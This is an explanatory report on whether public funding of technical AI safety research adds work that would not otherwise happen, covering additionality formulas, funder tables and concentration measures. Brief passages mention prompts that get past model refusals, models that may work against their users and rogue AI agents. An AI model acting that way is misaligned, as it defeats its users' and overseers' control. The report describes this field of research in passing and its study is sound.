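# Public funding of technical AI safety research and whether the work would happen without it

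## What additionality means and how it is calculated

Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work on making AI systems reliable, understandable and controllable. Interpretability researchers try to work out which of a trained model's internal computations lead to a given answer. Robustness researchers look for inputs that make a model misbehave, such as prompts that get past its refusals, and for ways to make the model resist them. Evaluation researchers build tests of what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developers intended. Research on laws, treaties and corporate rules belongs to AI policy, a separate subject.

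Companies, philanthropic donors and, to a lesser extent, governments pay for technical AI safety research. The companies are mainly frontier companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. Governments either employ researchers or give grants. Some of the money passes through pooled funds, in which several funders combine their money or choose grants through one process.

Additionality is the part of the funded research that would not have happened without the funding. A government that puts £10m into safety research may get less than £10m of extra research, because a donor might have paid for half of the projects anyway, and some of the researchers may have dropped other safety work to take the grant. Nobody can observe additionality directly, because it depends on what would have happened if the government had not provided the money.

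### The official vocabulary

When British government departments propose significant spending, they have to ask what would happen without it. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), the Treasury's guidance on judging proposals in advance, defines additionality as the outcomes that an intervention brings about, and deadweight as the outcomes that would have come about without it. For a research grant, deadweight is the part that covers work another funder would have paid for. The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the companion manual on judging programmes that are running or finished, uses the term "counterfactual" for what would have happened without the policy.

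The Treasury calls the counterfactual "business as usual" and warns officials that this does not mean doing nothing. Without the programme, people and organisations would still pursue their aims, and public bodies would still spend their existing budgets. In safety research, donors would still make grants, companies would still hire, and another public agency might fund the proposal. Officials who underestimate this activity will overestimate what their programme adds.

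The counterfactual is what would have happened without the programme, which is easily confused with the state of things before it began. The third edition of the UK government's *Additionality Guide*, which the regeneration agency English Partnerships issued in October 2008, gives an example with jobs. Employment in an area rises from 8,000 to 20,000 over ten years with a programme in place. It would have reached 15,000 without the programme, so the programme added 5,000 jobs, not 12,000. If employment would instead have fallen to 5,000, the same programme would have added 15,000. A government that starts funding a growing research field and then takes credit for all the growth makes the same mistake as counting all 12,000 jobs.

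A published method for detecting deception in a model is close to what economists call a public good, because anyone can use it and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Markets supply too little of such goods, which is a reason to expect some safety research to go unfunded. The Treasury accepts this undersupply as a ground for government action. How much a given grant adds is still uncertain, though, because donors may already be funding the same kind of work.

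Freed money is money that another funder saves because the grant pays for a project it would otherwise have funded. The 2008 guide describes a similar effect in housing. A scheme to house a particular group can look like a failure if other people move into the new homes, but the intended group may then move into the homes those people left.

Displacement is the loss of other safety research when a grant draws researchers away from it. The Treasury defines the word by place, since a subsidy in one town may pull businesses out of the next. Here it applies to researchers moving between lines of work. The Treasury tells officials to assume by default that every job a programme creates goes to someone who leaves another job. Even under that assumption, a researcher who leaves an advertising company to study robustness doesn't displace any safety research. Displacement occurs only when researchers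 leave other safety work and nobody replaces them.

Public money crowds in other funders when it causes them to give more than they otherwise would, and crowds them out when it causes them to give less. English Partnerships advised appraisers to worry about this only for very large interventions. This advice suits a housing scheme in a national economy, but a single government programme can be large relative to a small research field.

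### More money, more research, or the same research sooner

Spending on research can rise without more research being done. The Treasury separates inputs, such as workers and equipment, from outputs, which are what those inputs produce, and outcomes, which are the changes that follow. A grant that raises the pay of ten people who already work on interpretability adds to inputs. It may keep them in the field, which has some value, but they may run only the experiments they would have run without it.

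A grant can also change research that would have happened in some form without it. AMION Consulting's *The Additionality of Housing Supply Interventions* (2022), a study for the British housing department, counts an activity as additional if, because of the support, it takes place at all, on a larger scale or earlier. English Partnerships also counted better quality. In safety research, openness is an obvious kind of quality. A company might have run the same experiment and kept the result to itself, whereas the grant requires researchers to publish the result and perhaps the code.

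At the Treasury's standard discount rate of 3.5% a year, a benefit that comes two years late loses about 7% of its value, so by this measure a grant that only speeds a project up by two years achieves little. This method suits roads, but it suits safety research badly if the finding bears on a decision with a set date, such as whether to release a model, because a test that arrives after the release is much less useful. Funders therefore do better to record speed, scale and openness separately than to combine them in one figure.

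### The formula

English Partnerships calculated additionality by taking the gross effect of a programme, making deductions such as displacement, and then subtracting the result of the same sum for the counterfactual. It also allowed a shortcut. If a programme pays for 200 training places and 25% of them would have existed anyway, 50 are deadweight and 150 are additional. The government has since withdrawn the later Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide* as no longer current, but the logic survives in the Green Book. Extended to research grants, with terms for freed money and for partners who contribute alongside the government, the shortcut becomes:

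net new research = (1 − d) × [G × (1 − p + p × r) + M × (1 − q)]

- G is the public money.
- p is the share of G that goes to projects another payer would have funded.
- r is the share of the freed money that stays in safety research.
- M is the money that partners put in.
- q is the share of M that would have gone to safety research anyway.
- d is the share of the resulting research that displacement cancels out.

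All the shares run from 0 to 1. Inside the square brackets, G × (1 − p) is public money for projects that had no other funder. G × p is the deadweight. It frees an equal amount of other funders' money, of which G × p × r returns to the field. M × (1 − q) is the partners' money that is new to safety research. Multiplying by (1 − d) subtracts the work that researchers gave up to do the newly funded work.

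In a hypothetical example, a government puts £10m into a fund, but 40% of it goes to projects that someone else would have paid for, which leaves £6m. Partners add £5m, but 60% of that would have gone to safety research anyway, which leaves £2m. Displacement cancels a quarter of the combined £8m, so the net addition is £6m.

| Invented example, £m | No freed money stays (r = 0) | 80% of freed money stays (r = 0.8) |
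|---|---|---|
| Public money for projects with no other payer | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Freed money that stays in safety research | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Partners' money that is new to safety research | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Subtotal | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Lost to displacement | −2.0 | −2.8 |
| **Net new research** | **6.0** | **8.4** |

The press release for this fund would give its size as £15m and might add that each public pound attracted 50p from partners. Only 20p of that 50p is new to the field. The table also shows crowding out. Before displacement, other payers cut their safety spending by £4m in the left-hand column and by £0.8m in the right-hand one.

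Every share is an estimate, so it helps to check which ones affect the result most. The Treasury asks officials to vary their main assumptions and to find the "switching value", the value of an assumption at which a proposal stops being worth the money. Suppose the government in the example wants at least £7m of new research for its £10m. With the other figures fixed, at least a third of the freed money must stay in the field. Or suppose p was too optimistic, and 60% of the public money rather than 40% went to projects with another payer. The government then gets £1.5m less new research than it estimated if none of the freed money stays, but only £0.3m less if 80% stays. So a funder that knows the freed money will stay in the field can work with a less precise estimate of p.

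The formula measures research in pounds, so a brilliant project and a dull one count equally if they cost the same. It covers partners who join the fund but not outsiders who react to it, such as a donor who stops funding the field because they think the government now has it covered. Anyone applying the formula must also avoid counting the same pound twice. Money that a partner puts into the fund belongs under q, while public money spent on a project that the partner would otherwise have funded belongs under p.

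### Whose money the grant frees

Suppose a donor that gives only to AI safety has £1m left this year and is considering two £1m projects, one on interpretability and one on robustness. It prefers the interpretability project, but the government funds that first, so the donor funds the robustness project instead. If we count only the interpretability project, the government's grant was pure deadweight, because the work would have gone ahead without it. But the grant also freed the donor's £1m for the robustness project, which would otherwise not have happened.

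The gain is probably worth a little less than £1m, because the donor ranked the robustness project lower. It shrinks further if the donor has run out of good proposals and leaves the money unspent. But r is still likely to be high for a donor of this kind.

If a frontier company, rather than the donor, would have funded the interpretability project because it needed the result, the government's grant saves the company £1m. That money returns to a general budget, where safety research competes with product development, sales and computing power to train the next model. Unless the company keeps to a fixed safety budget, it will probably spend most of the money elsewhere, making r close to 0 and the grant nearly a subsidy for the company.

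The two cases overlap. A donor with interests in global health as well as AI may move freed money out of the field, and a company's safety team with a protected annual budget may behave much like a specialist donor. Still, a funder that learns someone else would have paid for the work also needs to find out who.

### How funders can test for it

Before making a grant, a funder can ask applicants what they would do if it turned them down. For housing, AMION Consulting recommends asking whether the developer could find finance elsewhere, whether another party could carry out the work, and whether the project needs several contributors who cannot coordinate on their own. A research funder could ask whether the team would drop the project, shrink it, delay it or seek funding elsewhere. Applicants can see which answer helps them, so the funder should treat a claim that they would drop the project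 with some suspicion.

A funder can also require applicants to disclose their current grants, pending applications and any offers from companies. This information is harder to falsify because the funder can check it with the other sources. But disclosure reveals only funding that applicants have already sought, and a good team that has applied nowhere else might well have found a donor a few months later.

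AMION's findings give some reason to think that checks before funding can limit deadweight. Deadweight had not been a significant factor in many of the projects it studied, apparently because officials had carefully examined whether the schemes would be financially viable without support. Where AMION did find deadweight, it mostly concerned the timing and type of building. But the evidence came from project documents and from interviews with project managers and others involved, who had reasons to think the support had mattered. An interpretability project also has no equivalent of the balance sheet that officials can use to test whether a housing scheme is viable.

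After awarding grants, the funder can follow up with the applicants it rejected. The share who carried out their projects anyway is a first estimate of p. The follow-up can also show who paid for the work, how late it started and how much smaller it was than proposed. The estimate is probably too low, because rejected proposals are on average weaker than successful ones and so less attractive to other funders.

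Comparing proposals just above and just below a funding cut-off deals with much of that problem. If reviewers score proposals and the money runs out at 70 points, a proposal with 71 and one with 69 are nearly alike, and chance largely decides which is funded. The grant then plausibly explains any later difference in what the teams produce. Evaluators call this a regression discontinuity design, and economists have used it to study grants in other sciences. According to the UK government's Magenta Book, it needs a substantial number of cases, and its results may not hold far from the cut-off. The second limit matters here because the best proposals score well above the cut-off and are the most likely to have found another funder without the grant.

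Freed money creates a further difficulty for both kinds of follow-up. The Magenta Book advises evaluators to keep the supported group and the comparison group from affecting each other. In the donor's case above they do, because the government may have rejected the robustness team, which the donor could then afford to fund only because of the grant. An evaluator would find both teams working and conclude that the grant made no difference. To estimate r, someone has to check the other payers' budgets to see what they did with the money they saved.

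A programme that makes thirty grants might have only five or six proposals close to the funding line on either side, and a comparison that small can easily miss a real effect or show a false one. A funder with more good proposals than money could draw lots among those its reviewers cannot separate, which makes the comparison fairer but no larger. For small programmes, the Magenta Book also covers methods like process tracing, in which the evaluator takes a single project and tests rival explanations of how it came about against documents and testimony. This can show whether a grant was decisive for one team, but not precisely how large the effect was. All these tests depend on records that funders must decide to keep at the start, especially the scores and contact details of rejected applicants.

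## Who pays for technical safety research

Outside the companies that build AI, private donors pay for most technical AI safety research. Governments provided between 14% and 20% of the non-company money in 2025, depending on what one includes. Their share for 2026 could be anywhere from 4% to 31%, depending mainly on whether the large sums that the UK, Canada and Germany promised that autumn are counted all at once or year by year. These shares leave out research council grants and several countries' programmes, so they are probably too low.

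### Donors

The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its September 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and expected to commit over $1bn in 2026. It committed $352m in August 2026 alone. Some of this money doesn't pay for research, because fieldbuilding means courses, events and other ways of bringing people into the field. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, estimated that the whole field spent about $9m in 2017.

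Much of the recent increase comes from very large grants, including $160m for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70m over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control models that may be working against their users. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its work, and it expects to keep turning down good proposals. If a government grant pays for work that Coefficient would otherwise have funded, Coefficient is therefore likely to spend the money on other safety research, though some of it may go unspent until staff have assessed other projects.

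The fullest list for other donors is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which runs to 1 November 2026. Manifund runs a website where applicants post projects publicly and donors choose which to fund. The bulletin describes many of its figures as best guesses from public information. It puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at $409m rather than $351m because it adds two public lists of grants, one for AI ($324.3m) and one for global catastrophic risks in general ($85.0m). These lists extend beyond technical work, and they omit some grants, such as the Resolution and Redwood grants.

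The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may have become the second-largest donor in 2026, but it has published little about where its money will go. Its "AI resilience" programme covers biological defence, cyber defence and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models. In June 2026 the foundation planned to invest over $1bn across all its programmes within a year. It was also finalising more than $130m of resilience grants, but had not published a list of them by 1 November. Manifund estimates the foundation's AI safety giving for 2026 at $250m. It also cites a September report by Inside Philanthropy, a trade publication, that the foundation had approved over $750m in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200m. Whether this counts as donor money is debatable, because the foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value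 and an OpenAI co-founder runs the resilience programme.

Several other large funding totals cover much more than technical research. Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give, directed over $60m in 2025 and aimed to direct $200m in 2026, though it has since taken down the page with that target. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, planned to give up to $100m in 2026 across all its interests, including animal welfare. Its only named AI programme is in governance. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, planned to raise about $100m, much of it to build up safety work and international cooperation in Asia and Europe.

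The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35m in 2025 and $64m in 2026. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, together funded its main 2026 round, so Moskovitz's money appears under more than one funder. Tallinn's priorities include liability laws and data centre certification as well as technical safeguards. Schmidt Sciences, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gives less, but its money is easier to classify because it goes mostly to academic research. It gave $10m to 27 AI safety projects in 2025.

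Some of the list's estimates are rougher than others. Manifund expects the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools donors' money to fill urgent gaps, to make $40m of grants in 2026, based on private communications, but its own grants database lists $25m for that year.

### Governments

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) funds the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks. In its research spending plans, DSIT (2025) allotted the institute £66m for 2025/26 and £60m for each of the following four years to maintain its current operations, a cut of 9% before inflation. DSIT warned that its final accounts might differ from these plans because it can move money between years and programmes. The institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models, according to DSIT's annual report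 (2026).

Three months after that report, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120m for the institute, equal to two years of its planned budget. The Treasury gave the money as a single sum, but if the institute spread it evenly over 2027/28 to 2029/30, it would have £100m a year instead of £60m.

Most of the AI security funding in the same Budget has little to do with making AI systems reliable or controllable. techUK's *Budget Bytes*, a summary by the technology industry's trade association, puts the AI security measures at over £415m. The institute gets less than a third of that, and the rest pays for work such as detecting biological threats and defending computer networks. Professional Security's *Budget comments* also lists £40m for a National Agentic Security Unit, which is closer to technical safety research but will mainly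 investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents.

British research agencies also fund safety work, but DSIT's plans listed only the agencies' total budgets for 2025/26: £8.8bn for UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for the research councils, and £184m for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. If UKRI spent just 1% of its budget on technical AI safety, that would be £88m, more than the whole budget of the AI Security Institute.

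Canada and Germany promised a single non-profit more than the extra £120m. In September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced up to 300m Canadian dollars from the two governments, or about $210m at an assumed 70 US cents to the Canadian dollar. That is about six times the $35m or so it had raised earlier (The Logic, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). It is developing "Scientist AI", a system meant to have no goals of its own, which could monitor other AI systems and block dangerous actions.

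The two contributions don't quite match the headline. The Polish news report *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* (TVN24) gives Canada's as 150m Canadian dollars and Germany's as €100m, or over 160m Canadian dollars. The money also serves industrial policy. It will help pay for computing infrastructure in Canada and an office in Berlin, and ministers from both countries presented it as a way to strengthen their technological sovereignty. Either government might have spent something on domestic computing without any interest in safety, so some of the sum may not be additional.

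In the United States, the National Science Foundation and the defence research agency DARPA jointly run AI Forge, which funds university research on subjects such as interpretability and control. They work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models. Manifund lists awards of about $1.5m each for the programme's second call for proposals. The shares calculated below leave out AI Forge, UKRI and ARIA grants, and the programmes of the EU, Australia, Singapore, Japan and China, all of which a complete public total would include.

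### Companies

Frontier companies pay their safety researchers and supply the computing power for their experiments. They generally report research and development as one sum in their accounts, and separating out the safety part would be hard even for them. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it both easier to control and easier to sell. Outsiders can estimate spending on safety staff by multiplying a guess at their number by a guess at the cost of each. Spending on computing is harder to estimate because a single large experiment may cost more than the people who run it.

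Money that companies give to outside researchers is easier to see. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier companies, set up a fund of over $10m in 2023, gave out most of it in 2024 and 2025 and now seems to be winding it down, according to Manifund. Mercor, a company that supplies training data and human experts to AI developers, committed $5m in September 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business back the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27m run by the AI Security Institute, but have not published how much each gave. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing power it valued at $250m over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

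### The payers side by side

Amounts in the table are in US dollars unless marked otherwise, with pounds converted at about $1.34, the rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The British financial year 2025/26 appears beside the calendar year 2025. All donor figures except Coefficient's come from Manifund.

| Payer | 2025 | 2026 | What the figure counts |
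|---|---|---|---|
| **Donors** | | | |
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | over $1bn | Commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, some lasting several years |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m | Estimate that includes biological and cyber defence |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Money it directs for donors; the 2026 figure is a former target |
| Macroscopic | $30m | up to $100m | The 2026 figure covers all its causes |
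| Astralis Foundation | no annual figure | $100m | Target for money raised, including policy work |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Grants for technical, policy and other work |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45m | Expected first round of a new pooled scheme |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Estimates |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Mostly academic research; 2026 is an estimate |
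| Four smaller funds | $7m | $33m | BlueDot Impact, the GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund |
| **Governments** | | | |
| UK, AI Security Institute | £66m ($89m) | £60m ($81m) | Planned budget for one financial year |
| UK, extra money for the institute | none | £120m ($161m) | Single sum from the October 2026 Budget |
| Canada and Germany, for LawZero | none | up to CAD 300m (about $210m) | Single sum, including computing infrastructure |
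| UK, National Agentic Security Unit | none | £40m ($54m) | Incident investigation and response |
| **Companies, outside support only** | | | |
| Nvidia | none | $250m | Computing over five years, at Nvidia's own valuation |
| Mercor | none | $5m | Research costs, including its own experts' time |

### Why the figures don't simply add up

Donors usually report what they commit in a year, even if the money will be spent over several years, while the UK institute's budget is for spending within the year. The two-year grant to Redwood Research comes to about $35m a year. Coefficient Giving also committed $68m over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, or about $23m a year. The timing of other commitments is less definite. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50m to the GTR AI Safety Fund over "three to seven years", which is between about €7m and €17m a year. So a donor can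 double its commitments in one year without doubling the research it funds that year.

Money that passes through several funds can also be counted more than once. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, received a three-year grant of $25.6m from Coefficient in 2025 and began making grants of its own at scale in 2026. Adding up both organisations' giving may count the same dollars twice. Similarly, the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, put around $2m into Lightcone Commons. The same can happen between governments. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* describes a contribution to joint research that could appear in both countries' totals. The known overlaps are small, and Manifund doubts that they change its overall picture much.

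Counting policy and public communication together with technical work probably distorts the totals more. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, made $7.08m in grants in 2025, but $1m went to HITRECORD, an entertainment company. Most of the larger donors don't publish a separate figure for technical research, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much they spend on it.

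Donated computing power is hard to price. Nvidia values its promised donation at $50m a year, over half the UK institute's planned budget for 2026/27. The donation costs Nvidia about that much if it could have sold every hour to a paying customer, but much less if it has computing power to spare. It may also be worth less to researchers than the same amount in cash, because a team given $1m might have spent only part of it on computing.

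Credits for using AI models are even harder to value. HM Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give up to £200m of credits to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which also receives £100m of public money. The credits are nominally worth up to twice the government's contribution, but an extra query to an existing model may cost the company far less than it charges, and the lab may not use all its credits. Entering such gifts at list price inflates M, the money that partners put in, in the additionality formula.

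### The public share

The public share of funding depends on which payers are counted. A narrow count includes only payers whose figures mostly cover technical work: Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences among donors, and the AI Security Institute and the two governments that back LawZero on the public side. A wide count includes every donor on Manifund's list, uses the list's figure of $409m for Coefficient Giving in 2025, and adds the National Agentic Security Unit to the public side. Both counts exclude companies.

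For 2026, the answer also depends on whether one counts the new public funding promises. The middle column below includes only the UK institute's budget for the year, and the right-hand column adds the new promises in full.

| $m | 2025 | 2026, annual budget only | 2026, with new promises in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: public money | 89 | 81 | 81 + 161 + 210 = 452 |
| Narrow: donors | 351 + 10 = 361 | 1,000 + 20 = 1,020 | 1,020 |
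| **Narrow: public share** | 89 ÷ 450 = **20%** | 81 ÷ 1,101 = **7%** | 452 ÷ 1,472 = **31%** |
| Wide: public money | 89 | 81 | 452 + 54 = 506 |
| Wide: donors | 566 | 1,852 | 1,852 |
| **Wide: public share** | 89 ÷ 655 = **14%** | 81 ÷ 1,933 = **4%** | 506 ÷ 2,358 = **21%** |

Counting the promises in full raises the narrow 2026 share from 7% to 31%, a bigger change than switching definitions makes. The wide share is less reliable than the narrow one because it includes many private funders of AI policy but hardly any of the civil servants who work on it. Treating the OpenAI Foundation as a company would raise the wide share in the last column from 21% to 24%.

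Neither 2026 column is a fair comparison. The middle column compares one year of public spending with donor grants that may last several years, and the right-hand column includes money that governments may take years to pay. A rough correction is to assume that Coefficient pays half of each year's commitments in that year and half in the next. It would then have paid out about $260m in 2025 and $676m in 2026. On the narrow definition, the public share would be 25% in 2025 and 10% in 2026. If a quarter of the new money for the institute and LawZero also arrived in 2026, the 2026 share would be about 20%. So the public share of the money reaching researchers probably fell between the two years, even though governments promised far more in 2026.

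Programmes missing from the count could change the public share considerably. On the narrow definition, and before any correction for timing, governments would have matched donors in 2025 if the uncounted public grants came to about $272m. A hypothetical 1% of UKRI's budget would add $118m and raise the public share from 20% to 36%. Donors would still have paid for most of the work, but a funder relying on the 20% figure would badly underestimate how much public money was already in the field.

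### Tax relief

Governments also support research indirectly through the tax system. In many countries, donors to charity pay less tax, so the state in effect pays part of each gift. If the relief were worth 30 cents per dollar given, governments would have forgone about $108m in tax because of the $361m that the two donors in the narrow definition gave in 2025. Counting that as public money would raise the public share from 20% to 44%. The real figure depends on the donor's country, the type of asset and any cap on deductions. Companies can get similar support through research tax credits, for work that makes models more capable as well as work that makes them safer.

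However, tax relief is little help in judging whether the research would happen without public funding. If a donor would otherwise have given the money to a malaria charity and gets the same relief for either gift, the state pays nothing extra when the donor chooses AI safety. The donor also picks the projects, so the government cannot direct the relief towards research that nobody else would fund.

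## How concentrated the money and the work are

Coefficient Giving provides most of the private money for AI safety, while many companies, universities, non-profits and public institutes do the research. So whether anyone else would have paid for a government-funded project often depends on Coefficient Giving's opinion of it.

### Donors

Coefficient accounted for about 72% of the giving on Manifund's list in 2025. Its share falls to about 54% for 2026, because the other donors together expected to give more than five times as much as in 2025.

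Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each donor's percentage share of the total. A field with one donor scores 10,000 (100²), and a field with ten equal donors scores 1,000 (10 × 10²). Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal donors that would produce the same score. In 2025, Coefficient's 72.2% share contributes about 5,200 points and the other seven donors together add about 190, so the index is about 5,400, equivalent to fewer than two equal donors. For 2026 the index is about 3,300, equivalent to about three equal donors, although the list has thirteen names.

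Both results depend on what one counts.

| What is counted | Coefficient's share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, Manifund's figures | 72% | 5,400 |
| 2025, with Coefficient's own lower figure | 69% | 5,000 |
| 2025, adding the UK's AI Security Institute as a payer | 62% | 4,200 |
| 2026, Manifund's figures | 54% | 3,300 |
| 2026, adding Moskovitz's gifts through pooled funds to Coefficient's | 56% | 3,500 |
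| 2026, without the OpenAI Foundation | 62% | 4,200 |
| 2026, if four large donors give half the listed amounts | 65% | 4,500 |
| 2026, adding the new public promises in full | 42% | 2,200 |

Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies much of Coefficient's money, also put $29m into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and about $5m into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Moving that money into Coefficient's row makes little difference. The four large donors in the seventh row are the OpenAI Foundation, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic and Astralis. Their 2026 figures are targets, estimates or totals that include other causes. If they give half the listed amounts, most of the apparent fall since 2025 disappears. The last row treats the UK as one payer and splits LawZero's money evenly between Canada and Germany.

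The list also leaves out small donors. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of grants, covers more than 800 funders, though some of its totals are guesses and AI did most of the sorting by cause. If the small donors missing from the list gave $50m in 2025, that year's index would be about 4,600.

### FAR.AI's five supporters

FAR.AI, a non-profit founded in 2022, researches the robustness of AI systems and runs events for the field. In January 2026 it announced that a "diverse group" of organisations had committed over $30m to it during 2025. The announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), lists five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. The announcement doesn't break down the total.

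Coefficient appears to have provided nearly all of it. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, a third-party copy of the donor's grant record, lists a three-year grant of $28,675,000, dated September 2025, to expand the research team and start a fellowship programme and a governance team. It also mentions earlier support in April 2025. That matches *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)*, a page on the website of Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's own foundation, which records $6.65m over two years for events and outreach.

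The two grants total $35.3m, which is more than FAR.AI's headline figure. FAR.AI may have left out the April grant or chosen a round number. If Coefficient's share were as low as 75%, the total would be about $47m, which FAR.AI is unlikely to have described as "over $30 million". The other supporters tend to give much smaller sums. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants averaged about $390,000 in 2025, and the AI Safety Fund had only a little over $10m for all its grantees since 2023. If Coefficient's share was 95%, the Herfindahl index for FAR.AI's new funding is over 9,000, compared with 2,000 if five supporters had given equal amounts.

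Coefficient's two grants to FAR.AI are worth about $12.9m a year, more than Schmidt Sciences gave to all of AI safety in 2025. FAR.AI presented its mix of supporters as protection against changes in funding, but the other four would struggle to replace Coefficient's money if it left.

The same money can also reach researchers under another funder's name. FAR.AI gives grants to academics and independent researchers, which are paid for by $12m from Coefficient, according to its page *Grantmaking*. A researcher at Berkeley with one grant from FAR.AI and another from Coefficient would appear to have two funders, although the money for both grants comes from Coefficient.

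### Companies and universities

Published research is far less concentrated than donors' money, although companies get most of the attention. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. From 9,439 of their papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, a language model identified 1,178 as work on safety and reliability. Of these, 795 came from the universities and 383 from the companies.

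Many papers have authors from several institutions, so for most of their comparisons Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, they credited OpenAI with half the paper and half its citations. On this measure, Google DeepMind published more safety papers than any university, but no other company did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any university.

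For generative AI as a whole, the companies averaged 78 citations a paper and the universities 22. The Herfindahl index for this wider field is about 1,300 for papers and 1,700 for citations. Eleven equal institutions would score about 900, so the work in this sample is fairly widely distributed. But these scores are only loosely comparable with those for donors, because Strauss and colleagues picked the eleven institutions in advance, while the list of donors includes everyone Manifund considered large enough.

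The sample has no non-profits, government institutes or universities outside the United States, so it can't show what share of all safety research comes from companies. It also includes policy papers and work on bias, which fall outside technical safety research as defined here. It is missing one of OpenAI's most important papers, on training models to follow instructions, which has roughly 13,000 citations, so the real gap in citations is probably larger. Companies may also be doing more research than they publish. Strauss and colleagues found fewer public papers in 2024 than in 2023, and the drop was especially steep at Google DeepMind, which may be holding research back for competitive reasons.

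Citations also reflect how well known a product is, because researchers who build on a popular model tend to cite the paper that describes it, whether or not that paper did more for safety than an obscure one from a university.

### How many people do the work

Estimates of the number of safety researchers at a given company can differ more than tenfold. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field had the equivalent of 604 full-time technical researchers in 2025, including 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Its company estimates are based partly on published research agendas and include only teams that work on technical safety full-time.

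Olson (2026) made a rough count of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to a summary in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she found about 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

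OpenAI is unlikely to have gone from 15 safety researchers to 200 in a few months. The two counts must be based on different definitions, since many people at a company could be included or left out, such as engineers who build content filters, staff who test models before release, and researchers who make a model both more obedient and more useful. The UK's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, which is either half the size of OpenAI's safety workforce or several times larger, depending on the count.

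Large grants are now concentrating more of the independent work in a few organisations. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving described grants to Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI totalling about $298m, nearly 30% of the $1bn it expected to commit that year. Most of the grants above $20m it has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026. By contrast, BlueDot Impact's 1,181 "rapid grants" averaged about $3,000 each.

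### How one donor's decisions change additionality

When one donor has most of the money, p, the share of public money that goes to projects another funder would pay for, depends mostly on how closely the government's preferences match that donor's. A $10m project would take about 1% of what Coefficient expected to commit in 2026, but it would have used up all of Schmidt Sciences' safety giving for 2025 and a sixth of Longview's. If Coefficient turns the project down, few others can pay for all of it, so a public grant is likely to determine whether it goes ahead.

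If there were several large donors, research would depend less on public money. Suppose, for illustration, that each large donor has a 30% chance of funding a given unusual project. With five donors who judge independently instead of one, the chance that at least one funds it rises from 30% to 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). If the five rely on the same advisers, that chance falls towards 30%.

When Coefficient does like a project, it can quickly replace a withdrawn public grant. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10m for a new institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. A well-known team that loses its government money might therefore miss only a few weeks' work. An unknown team would probably wait longer, because Coefficient's staff have limited time to assess it.

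A government grant can add similar amounts of research whether or not another funder would have paid for most of the projects. Suppose a government spends £10m and 90% of any money this frees stays in the field. If another donor would have paid for 80% of the projects, the grant adds £9.2m of research before displacement, but the donor chooses £7.2m of that with the money it saved. If another donor would have paid for only 10%, the grant adds £9.9m, and the donor chooses only £0.9m of it. A government that copies Coefficient's choices is therefore in effect adding to Coefficient's budget. It adds research of its own choosing mainly by funding projects that Coefficient would refuse.

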